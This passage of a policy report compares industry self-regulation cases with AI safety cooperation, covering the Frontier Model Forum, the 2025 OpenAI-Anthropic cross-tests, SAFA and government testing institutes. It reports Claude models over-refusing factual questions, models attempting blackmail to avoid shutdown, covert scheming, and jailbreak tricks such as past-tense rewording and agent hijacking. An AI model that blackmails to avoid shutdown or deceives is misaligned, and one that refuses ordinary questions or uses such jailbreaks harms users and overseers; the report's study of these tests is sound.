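The Oil Spill Commission viewed Responsible Care more favorably. It reported that at industry meetings, executives of leading companies pressed laggards to comply, and that this mattered more than the formal power to expel them. King and Lenox considered the same kind of pressure, and their results suggest that it was too weak to change emissions. By 2002, the industry had replaced the old codes with a new management system and added a mandatory security program that third parties verified, according to Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of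 Industry Self-Regulation*, King now says the features of effective programs include impartial evaluation, an outside threat to discipline members, and a forum for revising the rules.

### Chips

Fourteen American semiconductor companies, including Intel, IBM, Texas Instruments and Motorola, set up the research consortium SEMATECH in 1987, after Japanese producers had taken much of the world market. Each company paid 1 percent of its semiconductor sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million a year. The Defense Department paid up to $100 million, slightly less than half the budget. About 220 of the 400 technical staff were on loan from the member companies and worked at SEMATECH's site in Austin, Texas, for 6 to 30 months.

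SEMATECH worked on methods for making chips, and its members developed the chips they sold. It could not sell semiconductor products, and members could spend as much as they liked on their own research. The members therefore shared the cost of testing equipment while still competing for customers.

Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-tech R&D subsidies*, examined how SEMATECH membership affected companies' research spending as a share of sales. They used accounts from 71 American semiconductor companies between 1970 and 1993, six of them members. They controlled for the company's age, its spending in the previous year, conditions across the industry and lasting differences between companies. Membership reduced research spending by 1 to 1.8 percent of sales. At the middle estimate of 1.4 percent, members spent about $300 million a year less than they otherwise would have, which lowered the industry's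 research spending by about 9 percent.

A fall in research spending sounds like a failure, but Irwin and Klenow think it shows that the members stopped duplicating one another's work. Suppose all 14 members are the same size. Their dues and the matching federal money give SEMATECH a budget worth 28 percent of one member's sales. Let θ be how much a dollar spent there is worth to a member, compared with a dollar spent in its own laboratory. The member can then cut its own research by 28θ percent of sales without knowing any less. After paying its dues, it saves

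28θ − 1 percent of sales.

A 1.4 percent saving requires a θ of only about 0.09. Because 14 companies used the result, a dollar spent at SEMATECH could save every member money even if it was worth only about nine cents to each.

Spending would also fall if the members had tried less hard. Suppose two companies each spend $10 million a year testing the same machines. They could save $10 million in total by running the tests once and sharing the results, and neither would learn less. They could save the same amount by agreeing not to outdo each other and each running half as many tests, but then both might learn less. To tell these cases apart, one has to look at what the spending produced.

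The evidence on that is thin. Intel believed it had saved $200 million to $300 million through better production, in return for about $17 million a year. Of the five members that answered a survey by Irwin and Klenow, two said they had cut their research spending because SEMATECH made it more efficient, and three reported no change. These answers suggest less duplication, but they are the members' own account. Members' profits rose by 5 to 7 percent of sales compared with those of non-members. That gain is much larger than their savings on research, and weaker competition could also raise profits. Productivity varied too much from year to year to show any effect. Less duplication is still the more likely explanation, because members remained free to compete with one another in research and had strong reasons to do so.

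SEMATECH also put smaller companies at a disadvantage. The minimum fee was more than 1 percent of sales for any company that sold less than $100 million of chips, and some small companies said they could not spare their best engineers for a year. Until 1991, makers of equipment developed with SEMATECH's help had to wait a year before selling it to non-members. Three members had left by 1993, complaining that the consortium was giving cash to equipment makers instead of developing better ways to make chips.

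Irwin and Klenow also considered whether SEMATECH committed its members to more of the research that also benefits their rivals. Companies tend to do too little of this research because each can wait for someone else to pay for it. Such a commitment would have been the best argument for the federal subsidy. Irwin and Klenow did not test for it directly, but they judged that the fall in spending fits better with less duplication. Much AI safety research also benefits rivals. If AI companies set up a joint safety programme and cut their own safety work to match, they would save money, but the total amount of safety research might hardly grow. An agreement meant to increase that total would also need a rule about how much members keep spending on their own safety research.

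### Cars

Car exhaust caused about 60 percent of American air pollution in the 1960s, and the federal government encouraged carmakers to develop controls together. The carmakers had shared their patents on pollution-control devices since 1955. In 1969 the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association under antitrust law, accusing them of using the arrangement to hold back pollution control.

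TIME's *Cooperation or Conspiracy* described the main allegations. Starting with the 1963 models, carmakers fitted all their cars with a simple connection that fed unburned gasoline from the crankcase back into the engine and cost the buyer $5 to $10. The department said that they could have done so a year earlier but had agreed to wait. It also said that executives had lied when they called it "technologically impossible" to put new exhaust controls on all 1966 models, and that the companies fitted those controls only because firms outside the car industry had developed similar ones.

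Cooperation could have this effect in two ways. A carmaker that shared a better device with its rivals gained no lead over them, so it had little reason to hurry to invent one. And as long as no company fitted the device, regulators could not point to a car on the road as proof that it could be done.

The case never went to trial. According to the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (1970), a grand jury had already investigated for 18 months without returning an indictment. The two sides negotiated for eight months and agreed on a consent decree, a settlement that a court can enforce, in which the carmakers admitted nothing. The judge approved it in October 1969. According to Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc* (1982), the decree barred the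 carmakers from sharing confidential information about emission controls and from conspiring to present a united front to regulators.

No court decided whether the carmakers had delayed anything. The plaintiffs in later private suits conceded that proof of a specific delay was not at issue, according to the ruling in *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution*. In 1976 an appeals court dismissed suits by 22 states and others because antitrust law did not provide the remedies they wanted, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *In Re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution* (1976). The joint work also produced a good deal of research. *Modified Final Judgment* (1982), a later version of the decree from the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, lists well over a hundred technical reports on subjects such as catalytic converters and the measurement of nitrogen oxides, some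 by Toyota, Nissan and Mercedes-Benz.

The 1982 judgment continued to ban agreements to delay installing pollution controls, but expressly allowed lawful joint research. This distinction is sensible because companies that share research can each still adopt a safety measure before the others, while companies that agree on a date let the slowest of them decide for everyone. An agreement among AI companies to hold back a dangerous model would differ from the carmakers' alleged agreement because it would delay a hazard rather than a protection. Outsiders may find it hard to tell the two kinds of agreement apart if the companies alone judge what is dangerous, and it is unclear whether antitrust law would treat them differently.

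### What separated success from failure

INPO and Responsible Care both followed a disaster, and both tried to protect an industry from the conduct of its worst members. But a nuclear operator had to let others inspect its plant and could lose its insurance over what they found, while a chemical company graded itself and risked almost nothing. King and Lenox conclude that self-regulation may need penalties imposed by "informed outsiders", who know enough to judge a company and have no stake in protecting it. INPO's inspectors only partly fit that description because they come from the industry, but the insurer and the NRC provided the independence they lacked.

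Electric utilities were less successful at policing themselves on coal ash, the toxic waste from coal-fired power plants. The Oil Spill Commission reported that utilities that had opposed regulation adopted a voluntary plan for managing the ash, and the federal environmental agency held off on regulating it. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of ash. This suggests that INPO succeeded more because of inspections and the regulator behind it than because power companies were especially responsible.

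Another possible explanation is that nuclear companies had more reason to be careful in the first place, because a nuclear accident can destroy the operator's own reactor, while much of the harm from chemical pollution falls on other people. A handful of cases cannot show how much each difference mattered. But none of the cases gives much support for relying on a promise that nobody outside the company checks.

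### Where AI differs

Only a few companies build frontier AI models, while INPO had 27 members in 2007 and the chemical study covered about 1,500 companies. A small group is easier to watch, and each member can see that its own conduct affects the others. But AI companies compete much harder than the early INPO utilities did, which makes peer inspection awkward. An engineer who spent two weeks inspecting a rival AI company would see much of what that company's competitors most want to know. Independent inspectors would avoid that problem, though they would have to learn what working engineers already know.

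AI also changes faster. INPO took a few years to set up its inspections, and it now returns to each plant every two years to look at much the same reactor. Responsible Care took more than ten years to introduce a mandatory program with outside verification. An AI company can train and release several generations of models in that time, so an inspection of one model is soon out of date. Inspectors would need to be on site continuously, or to examine how a company makes decisions as well as what it has built.

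Foreign competition was a minor issue for nuclear utilities, since a foreign power plant could hardly take their customers. After the Chernobyl accident, operators even set up an international counterpart to INPO, the World Association of Nuclear Operators. SEMATECH is the more worrying precedent. Its members cooperated to move faster because they were losing to Japan, and they turned away an American subsidiary of Hitachi that wanted to join. American AI companies that cooperate mainly to stay ahead of China could make the race more intense.

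The most serious difference may be that AI has no settled measure of safety. Nuclear inspectors can count emergency shutdowns and radiation doses, and King and Lenox could compare pounds of toxic chemicals from thousands of plants over ten years. But they warned that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries, because the chemical industry was one of the most closely measured in a country with elaborate reporting rules. AI companies can report a model's results on a particular test, but nobody has shown how those results relate to the chance of a disaster, so an AI version of Responsible Care could fail for years before anyone could prove it.

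## Rival companies sharing warnings and testing each other's models

The Frontier Model Forum is the AI industry's closest equivalent to INPO. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded the non-profit in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined later, and it had six members as of May 2026. Like INPO, the Forum lets competing companies learn from one another's mistakes, but it doesn't inspect or grade them, and each member decides what to reveal.

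The founders announced at launch that the Forum was open to companies that develop and deploy frontier models, show a strong commitment to safety and are willing to contribute to joint work. Companies do not have to pass an inspection to meet these conditions. Members also fund the Forum, and the founders helped pay for the AI Safety Fund, which gives grants to outside researchers.

Elon Musk's xAI, China's DeepSeek and France's Mistral are important developers, but they were not members of the Forum in May 2026, and all three received failing grades in the Future of Life Institute's latest ranking of companies' safety practices, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). If those grades are roughly right, the Forum's warnings do not reach some of the companies that most need them.

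### What members tell one another

In March 2025 all the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement to share three categories of information about dangers specific to frontier AI. The Forum had spent about a year settling the agreement's scope and legal protections with the companies' experts and lawyers, according to its *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*.

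| Category | Examples | What a rival can do with a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards), tampered training data | Try the same attack on its own model and fix the flaw |
| Threats | People trying to break into or manipulate a model, and the traces they leave | Watch for the same people and block them |
| Capabilities of concern | Help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, hacking, acting without human control | Test its own models for the same ability |

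Only member companies receive the information, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine purposes they may use it for. For example, a company may use a warning to write new safety tests, improve its monitoring, or generate artificial training data that closes a known safety gap. It may not use the warning to improve its products in general.

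That limit would be hard to enforce. Once engineers learn that a rival's model can do something remarkable, they know it is possible and cannot forget that when planning their own company's next model. The Forum describes no way of checking how companies use the information they receive.

The narrow scope is also the main protection against antitrust trouble, since none of the categories involves information about prices or business plans. The Forum says its legal and technical systems keep exchanges confidential and protect intellectual property, but it does not explain how those systems work, including who inside a company may see a warning.

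Some of the three categories are easier to share than others. A company that reports a jailbreak reveals little about itself, because the attack probably threatens its rivals as well. A company that reports a dangerous new capability also reveals how advanced its work is, the drawback Ding modelled, and because the agreement is voluntary, it can stay silent. The agreement therefore probably works better for warnings about jailbreaks and hackers than for early news of a dangerous model, which rivals would need most if they were to slow down together.

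The Forum also wants to keep sharing separate from incident reporting, in which a company formally notifies a government after something has gone wrong. It argues that if sharing a warning triggered a legal duty to report, companies would share less. This is a sensible concern, particularly for near misses, which companies can easily keep to themselves. However, the separation means that six companies could all know about a danger before any regulator does. Forum members may brief governments voluntarily, as INPO did twice, and the Forum is exploring ways to share more with governments.

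### The first year of sharing

In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum reported that its members had shared information in all three categories. *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* lists security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures among the shared information. The Forum had also used the information to develop guidance and test data for "dual-use" prompts, which are questions about biology or computer security that could come from either a researcher or an attacker. It planned to invite other frontier companies to join a trial of the agreement.

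In May it added that sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms", but it named none of them.

These statements make it plausible that the system works, but they don't show how well. The Forum has not said how many warnings members sent, how quickly they sent them, or how many led to a fix. One company could have supplied most of the material. The Forum also has not reported any case in which a warning led a member to delay a release.

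The Forum could easily measure some of this without exposing secrets. It could count how many shared jailbreaks worked on each member's models when the member received them and how many still worked a month later, then publish the totals without naming companies. The totals would help distinguish a useful exchange from an inactive one, though they would not measure the risk of a catastrophe. Responsible Care also looked successful until outsiders compared its members with other companies.

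### Chinese rivals and distillation

In April 2026 the companies began to use the Forum against a commercial threat. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the three companies were sharing information to detect adversarial distillation. In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. This is much cheaper than developing the same abilities from scratch and doesn't require hacking.

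Accusations of copying went back more than a year. Soon after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft accused it of copying from ChatGPT, and in February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distillation, according to *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026) from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a national security research institute in Washington. FDD welcomed the companies' cooperation and noted that many leading Chinese models are free or cheaper than American ones, so copying is a serious business risk.

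Distillation can also be a safety problem. The copier chooses which answers to train on, so it can acquire a model's dangerous abilities without its refusals. Copying also shortens the lead of the most advanced companies, and the models of racing by Armstrong and colleagues and by Gan both suggest that a shorter lead makes restraint harder. American companies could slow down more easily if their AI models were harder to copy.

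But this argument only works if the companies spend the extra time on safety. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are also racing one another, and keeping DeepSeek further behind doesn't widen the gaps among the three.

What the companies are trying to stop can help distinguish their motives. If safety were the main aim, they would focus on the extraction of knowledge about weapons or hacking, and worry much less about the copying of a model's skill at writing marketing emails. Bloomberg describes the target as distillation that violates the companies' terms of service, which would cover both. The Forum's May 2026 brief, published a month later, also lists its three categories of safety information without mentioning distillation.

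The arrangement serves both purposes, but the commercial one would have been enough to bring it about, so it is weak evidence about cooperation on safety. Each company gains from catching copiers and loses no sales by helping the others catch them, so none has much reason to stop cooperating. But a company that slows down a release may lose customers to the rivals it is cooperating with.

Critics also dispute that distillation is wrong in itself. According to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026), they call it a standard part of AI development and consider Anthropic poorly placed to object after it paid $1.5 billion to settle a copyright lawsuit over pirated books. Efforts to contain Chinese developers could also hinder research. In Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former technology adviser in the Biden White House, says that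 losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research". Many of these models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and modify them, which also makes them easier to study for safety. A wider campaign against Chinese models might cut off that access, though sharing evidence about copiers does not.

FDD wants the government more involved. In July 2025 the Trump administration proposed a centre where AI companies could share threat information with each other and with federal agencies. In February 2026 a senior cybersecurity official said there was no timeline for setting it up.

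### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other

A company can warn others only about problems it has found. In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic went further and ran their own safety tests on each other's models. They published the results simultaneously on 27 August.

| | OpenAI's tests of Anthropic | Anthropic's tests of OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3, o4-mini |
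| Main subjects | Obeying the right instructions, jailbreaks, factual errors, scheming | Helping with misuse, flattery, sabotage, self-preservation |
| Scale | About 1,200 jailbreak attempts and 1,300 scheming runs for each model | 50 open-ended audits of each model, each about 100 turns long |
| Main weakness found | Refusing to answer many factual questions | Three of the four models too willing to help with dangerous requests |

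Access was limited to models that were already public, and OpenAI (2025) reached Claude through the same kind of public interface that paying customers use. Each company relaxed some of the safeguards outside its models, such as filters, because these would have blocked the tests before the model could respond. The testers could therefore see how the models themselves behaved, but learned nothing about models still in development.

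OpenAI's jailbreak test used 60 forbidden questions and rewrote each in about 20 ways, for example by translating it or telling the model to ignore its rules. The Claude models resisted most attempts, as did o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI's two reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Putting the question in the past tense was one of the most effective tricks. When asked how people used to do something harmful, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 sometimes explained it as history. The same trick worked often on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and sometimes on o4-mini. Because five models from two companies shared this weakness, companies have good reason to tell each other about the jailbreaks they find.

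In another test, the models had to act as a maths tutor who never gives away the answer. Sonnet 4 withheld the answer when a user claimed to have a programme director's permission or appealed for sympathy, but was more likely to reveal it when told that the rules had just changed. OpenAI's o3 had roughly the opposite weakness. Each company could have learned something from the cases where the other's model did better.

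The scheming tests put models in 13 situations where they could gain by being dishonest, and ran each one 100 times. In one, a model faced an impossible programming task and could pretend to have finished it. OpenAI found almost no difference between the two companies' models overall. On factual questions without web access, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70 percent of the time, which reduced their false statements but made them less useful. o3 answered far more questions and gave more correct answers, but also more wrong ones.

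Anthropic used AI agents to hold thousands of simulated conversations with each model, and also built detailed fictional scenarios by hand. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reported that none of the models seemed seriously misaligned. According to a summary of Anthropic's report, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, OpenAI's o3 behaved better than Anthropic's Opus 4 on most measures, though it wrongly refused requests in about 4 percent of extreme cases, compared with less than 1 percent for Sonnet 4. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were much more willing than o3 or the Claude models to help with drug synthesis, biological weapons and terrorist attacks, often after little more than a direct request. Every model would attempt blackmail to avoid being shut down if the scenario gave it a clear opportunity and a strong enough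 reason.

The o4-mini results may be the most useful, because anyone who saw only OpenAI's jailbreak scores would have thought the model safer than it was. VentureBeat's *OpenAI Anthropic cross tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks* summed up both reports as finding that reasoning models resist jailbreaks, and o4-mini did resist them in OpenAI's test. In Anthropic's tests, however, it readily helped with dangerous requests. The results don't contradict each other, because the test conditions differed and Anthropic sometimes gave models permissive instructions.

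Neither set of tests supports a ranking of the two companies. OpenAI developed many of its tests by looking for weaknesses in its own models, which could make other models look better than they are. It also used an automatic grader that made more mistakes on the Claude models, often because they declined a request indirectly. After checking by hand, OpenAI concluded that these mistakes explained most of the apparent gap between Claude and OpenAI's reasoning models. Anthropic relied heavily on Claude to score the conversations, and its set-up was poorly suited to OpenAI's reasoning models.

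Safety improvements are hard to trace to the exchange. OpenAI pointed to GPT-5, which it said did better on flattery, factual errors and misuse. But GPT-5 came out in early August, before the reports, and OpenAI credited the gains on misuse partly to its own new training method. Anthropic released its testing materials so that others could use them without a formal partnership, but the summary of its report mentions no change to a Claude model. OpenAI found that Anthropic's criticisms broadly matched problems it was already working on, so the exchange seems to have revealed few problems that were new to OpenAI. Confirmation from a rival still has some value, since it is harder to dismiss than a company's own findings.

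Companies can also test a rival's public models without the rival's help. In *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models*, OpenAI and the independent evaluator Apollo Research looked for covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task. They found such actions in OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Opus 4. A formal exchange adds relaxed safeguards and a commitment to publish. It could also provide access to unreleased models, but the 2025 exchange did not.

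### A standards body for three companies

A year later, OpenAI and Anthropic were working with Google DeepMind on a more permanent arrangement. On 15 September 2026, OpenAI's head of global policy, Chris Lehane, told reporters that the three companies had been discussing safety for several weeks, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). He compared this to airlines helping one another on safety and did not think the companies needed an exemption from antitrust law. Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not immediately comment.

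The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the talks had started before Amodei called for a slowdown in his essay of 12 September. Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had publicly proposed an American standards body on 14 July, according to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026).

Most of what is known about the plan comes from unnamed people who spoke to The Information in late September. The companies intended to create a Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) by early 2027. The Chinese financial journalist 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, lists four tasks from that reporting:

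- supporting tests by outsiders before a model's release
- writing rules for how companies report safety and security incidents
- turning companies' earlier voluntary promises into specific practices
- setting qualifications for independent auditors

SAFA would go much further than the Forum, whose members tell one another about dangers, by defining what a careful company has to do. Shared tests could also fix a problem with the 2025 exchange, in which each company used methods designed around its own models.

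The group had not decided whether SAFA would test models itself or leave that to the Commerce Department's testing centre. It had discussed possible leaders, including the former White House AI adviser Sriram Krishnan and the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice, and possible scientific advisers, including METR's founder, Beth Barnes. Some of the people it had discussed had not yet heard from the companies.

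The companies are modelling SAFA on FINRA, the private organisation that regulates American brokerage firms, but FINRA gets much of its power from the government. A brokerage that deals with the public generally has to belong to FINRA, which can fine or expel members and is supervised by a federal agency. SAFA would have no government oversight, and Stan (2026) notes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the reports do not explain how it would enforce its standards. Without a penalty for leaving or failing to meet the standards, SAFA would be closer to Responsible Care than to FINRA.

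The companies originally wanted federal involvement. According to 李, the White House drafted an order for a public-private body, but the effort stalled after the chief executives of Meta and Nvidia publicly opposed new AI rules. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government went further. If the government later adopts those standards, SAFA could be a step towards binding rules. It could also give politicians a reason to leave the matter to the industry, as happened with coal ash.

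The plan's limited participation is also a problem. Meta and many developers of open models were not expected to face assessment in the first round, though SAFA's standards could apply to them once their models became capable enough. Leaving them out spares smaller developers a costly process at first, but it also means three companies would write rules their competitors might have to follow later. Some people in the industry fear that SAFA will become a barrier to entry.

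### Why sharing does not end the race

Sharing reduces the work each company has to do on safety. A company that receives a collection of jailbreaks does not have to discover them all itself, and one that can borrow a rival's tests does not have to design its own. This could help smaller developers most, if they were allowed to join. But it only weakens the incentive to race if a company loses this help when it races.

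In the two-company example, a company gets 6 if both are careful, 8 if it races alone, 3 if both race, and 2 if it is careful while its rival races. Suppose sharing saves each careful company k points. A careful company then gets 6 + k if its rival is careful and 2 + k if its rival races, so being careful is the better choice in both cases if k is above 2. But a Forum member receives warnings even if it rushes its next release. If a racing company also saves k points, it gets 8 + k or 3 + k, and racing is better by the same amount as without sharing.

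Shared tests are more promising than shared warnings in this respect, because a company that skips testing gains nothing when tests get cheaper. But the tests themselves may be a small part of the cost of being careful. Suppose, with invented numbers, that testing a model costs $20 million and delays its release by ten weeks, and that each week of delay costs $30 million in business lost to rivals. The total cost is then $320 million. If using another company's tests halves the testing bill and saves two weeks, the total falls by about a fifth, to $250 million, of which $240 million is due to the remaining delay.

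If the rival had to wait the same eight weeks, neither company would lose customers to the other, and most of that $240 million cost would disappear. The Forum's agreement and the 2025 exchange do not affect when anyone releases a model, so they do not reduce this cost. Rivals could agree on a common waiting period, but agreeing on release dates carries a much greater antitrust risk than exchanging jailbreaks.

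Cross-testing could still help indirectly, by letting companies see how careful their rivals are. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can both hold back if each quickly notices when the other speeds up. The 2025 exchange came too late to give such notice, because GPT-4o had been on the market for more than a year when Anthropic tested it. Neither company learned what the other was building. Tests of unreleased models would reveal much more, but they would also show a competitor what is coming, so there is good reason for someone other than a rival to run them.

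Customers might also reward the safer company if test results were public and easy to compare. The 2025 results were public, but OpenAI warned against drawing sweeping conclusions from them, and a buyer would have struggled to tell which company was safer. Standard tests like those SAFA might develop would make comparison easier, but they would also tempt companies to train their models to score well on them.

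AI companies still face pressure to race. OpenAI's co-founder Wojciech Zaremba described common safety standards as an open question amid billions of dollars of investment and a "war for talent, users, and the best products", according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models*. In July 2026, when companies had been sharing information through the Forum for more than a year, the Future of Life Institute found that the largest companies had weakened key safety commitments while their models grew more powerful. Axios reported that Anthropic came first in the institute's ranking with a C+, ahead of OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. Membership in the Forum did not prevent the companies from weakening their commitments, though they might have weakened them further without it.

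OpenAI and Anthropic also disagreed that month about how much testing the law should require. Axios reported that Anthropic had supported a version of a Massachusetts bill that would require companies to have independent testers check their models for catastrophic risks every six months and to publish the findings. The state's attorney general could have sued companies that did not comply. OpenAI endorsed a weaker version.

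## Government institutes that test models before release

AI companies hesitate to show unreleased models to their rivals, but they can show them to a government, which has no competing product. Britain and the United States each run an institute that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, often before release. Neither institute can require a company to submit a model or stop the company from releasing it.

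### Two institutes, five names

Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and recast it as the AI Security Institute in early 2025 (IT Pro, *UK government signs up Anthropic to improve public services*). It is part of the government's science department. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that the institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release, and has attracted top technical staff despite paying less than industry.

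The British government has signed agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind that cover much more than testing. The government and Anthropic agreed to explore how Claude models could improve public services. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025) describes a "shared intent" to work together on scientific breakthroughs and security. AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* describes a related research partnership, which includes work on monitoring the reasoning that models write out before they answer. Britain is therefore testing models from companies that it also wants as suppliers and partners, which might make it reluctant to offend them.

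The American institute began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute and signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. In 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and, as SSTI reported, made it the industry's main point of contact in the government. In May 2026 CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated the earlier ones. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports more than 40 evaluations by the center, including some of models that were still unreleased. Companies often supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can also see capabilities that the safeguards would block.

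By November 2026 the centre had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super Intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence* lists the centre's duties, which include testing for risks such as hacking and biological and chemical weapons, and studying foreign models. The centre also has to protect American technology from "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad, so it both examines American companies and defends their interests.

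| | UK institute | US centre |
|---|---|---|
| Companies with agreements | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI |
| Yearly budget | About $80 million | $10 million |
| Can demand a model | No | No |
| Can block a release | No | No |

The budgets come from ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), which also reported that one director of the centre lost the job within days of being hired in April 2026, and that the next resigned after a few months. The centre also stopped publishing its safety reports, and in August Congress started asking why. Two former officials said that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report to it informally. Critics fear that political appointees could now soften the centre's findings, while others hope that closeness to the president will bring the centre more money.

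The British institute has more money but less control over its access to models. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported in September that the institute would not get to test the two companies' new models, and that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month. The companies were responding in part to the Trump administration. *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026), citing the Telegraph, reported that the administration had asked American developers not to share new models with the British before release, and that it dropped the request in October. Voluntary access therefore depends on the goodwill of both the company and its home government.

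### A test of ChatGPT agent

In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published accounts of their work with both institutes. AISI welcomed the accounts in *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*. The products in OpenAI's account included ChatGPT agent, which browses the web and operates a computer on a user's behalf.

The British team began work in May 2025, about two months before OpenAI released the agent on 17 July. It looked for ways around the safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI gave the team much more access than customers get, including prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the models that do not refuse requests, and the written reasoning of the model that monitors for misuse. The team sent OpenAI more than a dozen vulnerability reports, covering both the agent and the later GPT-5. OpenAI fixed some of the vulnerabilities by changing the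 product and others by retraining its filters.

The American centre also got early access and used it to learn how the system worked, but it attacked the agent only after release. It found two security flaws, which OpenAI's engineers first thought were useless to an attacker because of other protections. The centre then combined the flaws with a hijacking attack, in which hostile instructions take over an agent, and this worked about half the time. It would have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and pose as the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them.

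Only OpenAI could have delayed the release. The account is also OpenAI's own, so it might leave out problems the company did not fix. Still, the testers found flaws that the company's engineers had missed or dismissed. It is not clear that the exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic did the same.

The timing is less reassuring, because customers were already using the agent when the centre found the two flaws. Late discovery matters little if the company can repair the flaw in a day, but much more if the danger is information the model can provide, such as how to make a weapon. It matters most if the company has let people download the model, because it cannot take those copies back.

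### The executive order of June 2026

The United States moved closer to routine testing on 2 June 2026, when Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. He had rejected an earlier draft in May, hours before the planned signing, reportedly because David Sacks raised concerns. That draft would have given the government up to 90 days to examine a model, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. Some in the industry wanted 14 days, and the final order allows 30.

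The order, printed in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out these steps:

1. The government develops a classified test of how well AI models can hack.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, decides what level of ability makes a model a "covered frontier model".
3. A developer may ask whether a model it is building meets that definition.
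4. If so, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly to help protect critical infrastructure such as power and water systems.

The 30 days come before the model's release to partners, and the order sets no minimum time between that release and the public one. The order also rules out using this process to create a compulsory licence. The tests cover only hacking, so a model that could help make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not qualify.

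Officials finished the detailed framework by the August deadline, but Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would see it. The AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among the participants. It also says that, judging by leaks, the framework seems to leave out many of the main AI safety concerns.

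In a letter on 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and 27 other organisations asked Trump to publish the White House framework for testing AI models. The signatories, which included groups as far apart politically as Americans for Prosperity and Public Citizen, accepted that the government might need to withhold some parts for security, but wanted it to disclose the standards, requirements and structure. They argued that secrecy puts smaller and open-source developers at a disadvantage, and that Congress cannot easily write a law on testing without knowing how the existing process works. CBS News reported the next day that the framework was still secret (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026).

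It is also unclear how voluntary the process will be in practice. The law firm Ropes & Gray's *Trump’s AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) says it has "mandatory implications". A company that hopes to sell to the government may find it hard to refuse a request from the NSA. If so, the order could bind large federal suppliers more tightly than its wording suggests, but have little effect on a company that doesn't want federal business.

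### Proposals to make testing binding

Some AI companies want the law to go further. The strictest of their main proposals, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, is modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration. Developers would have to let a qualified outsider test any model above a certain threshold of computing power for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release if it found the risk unacceptable. A government agency could run the tests, or it could authorise and inspect private testers.

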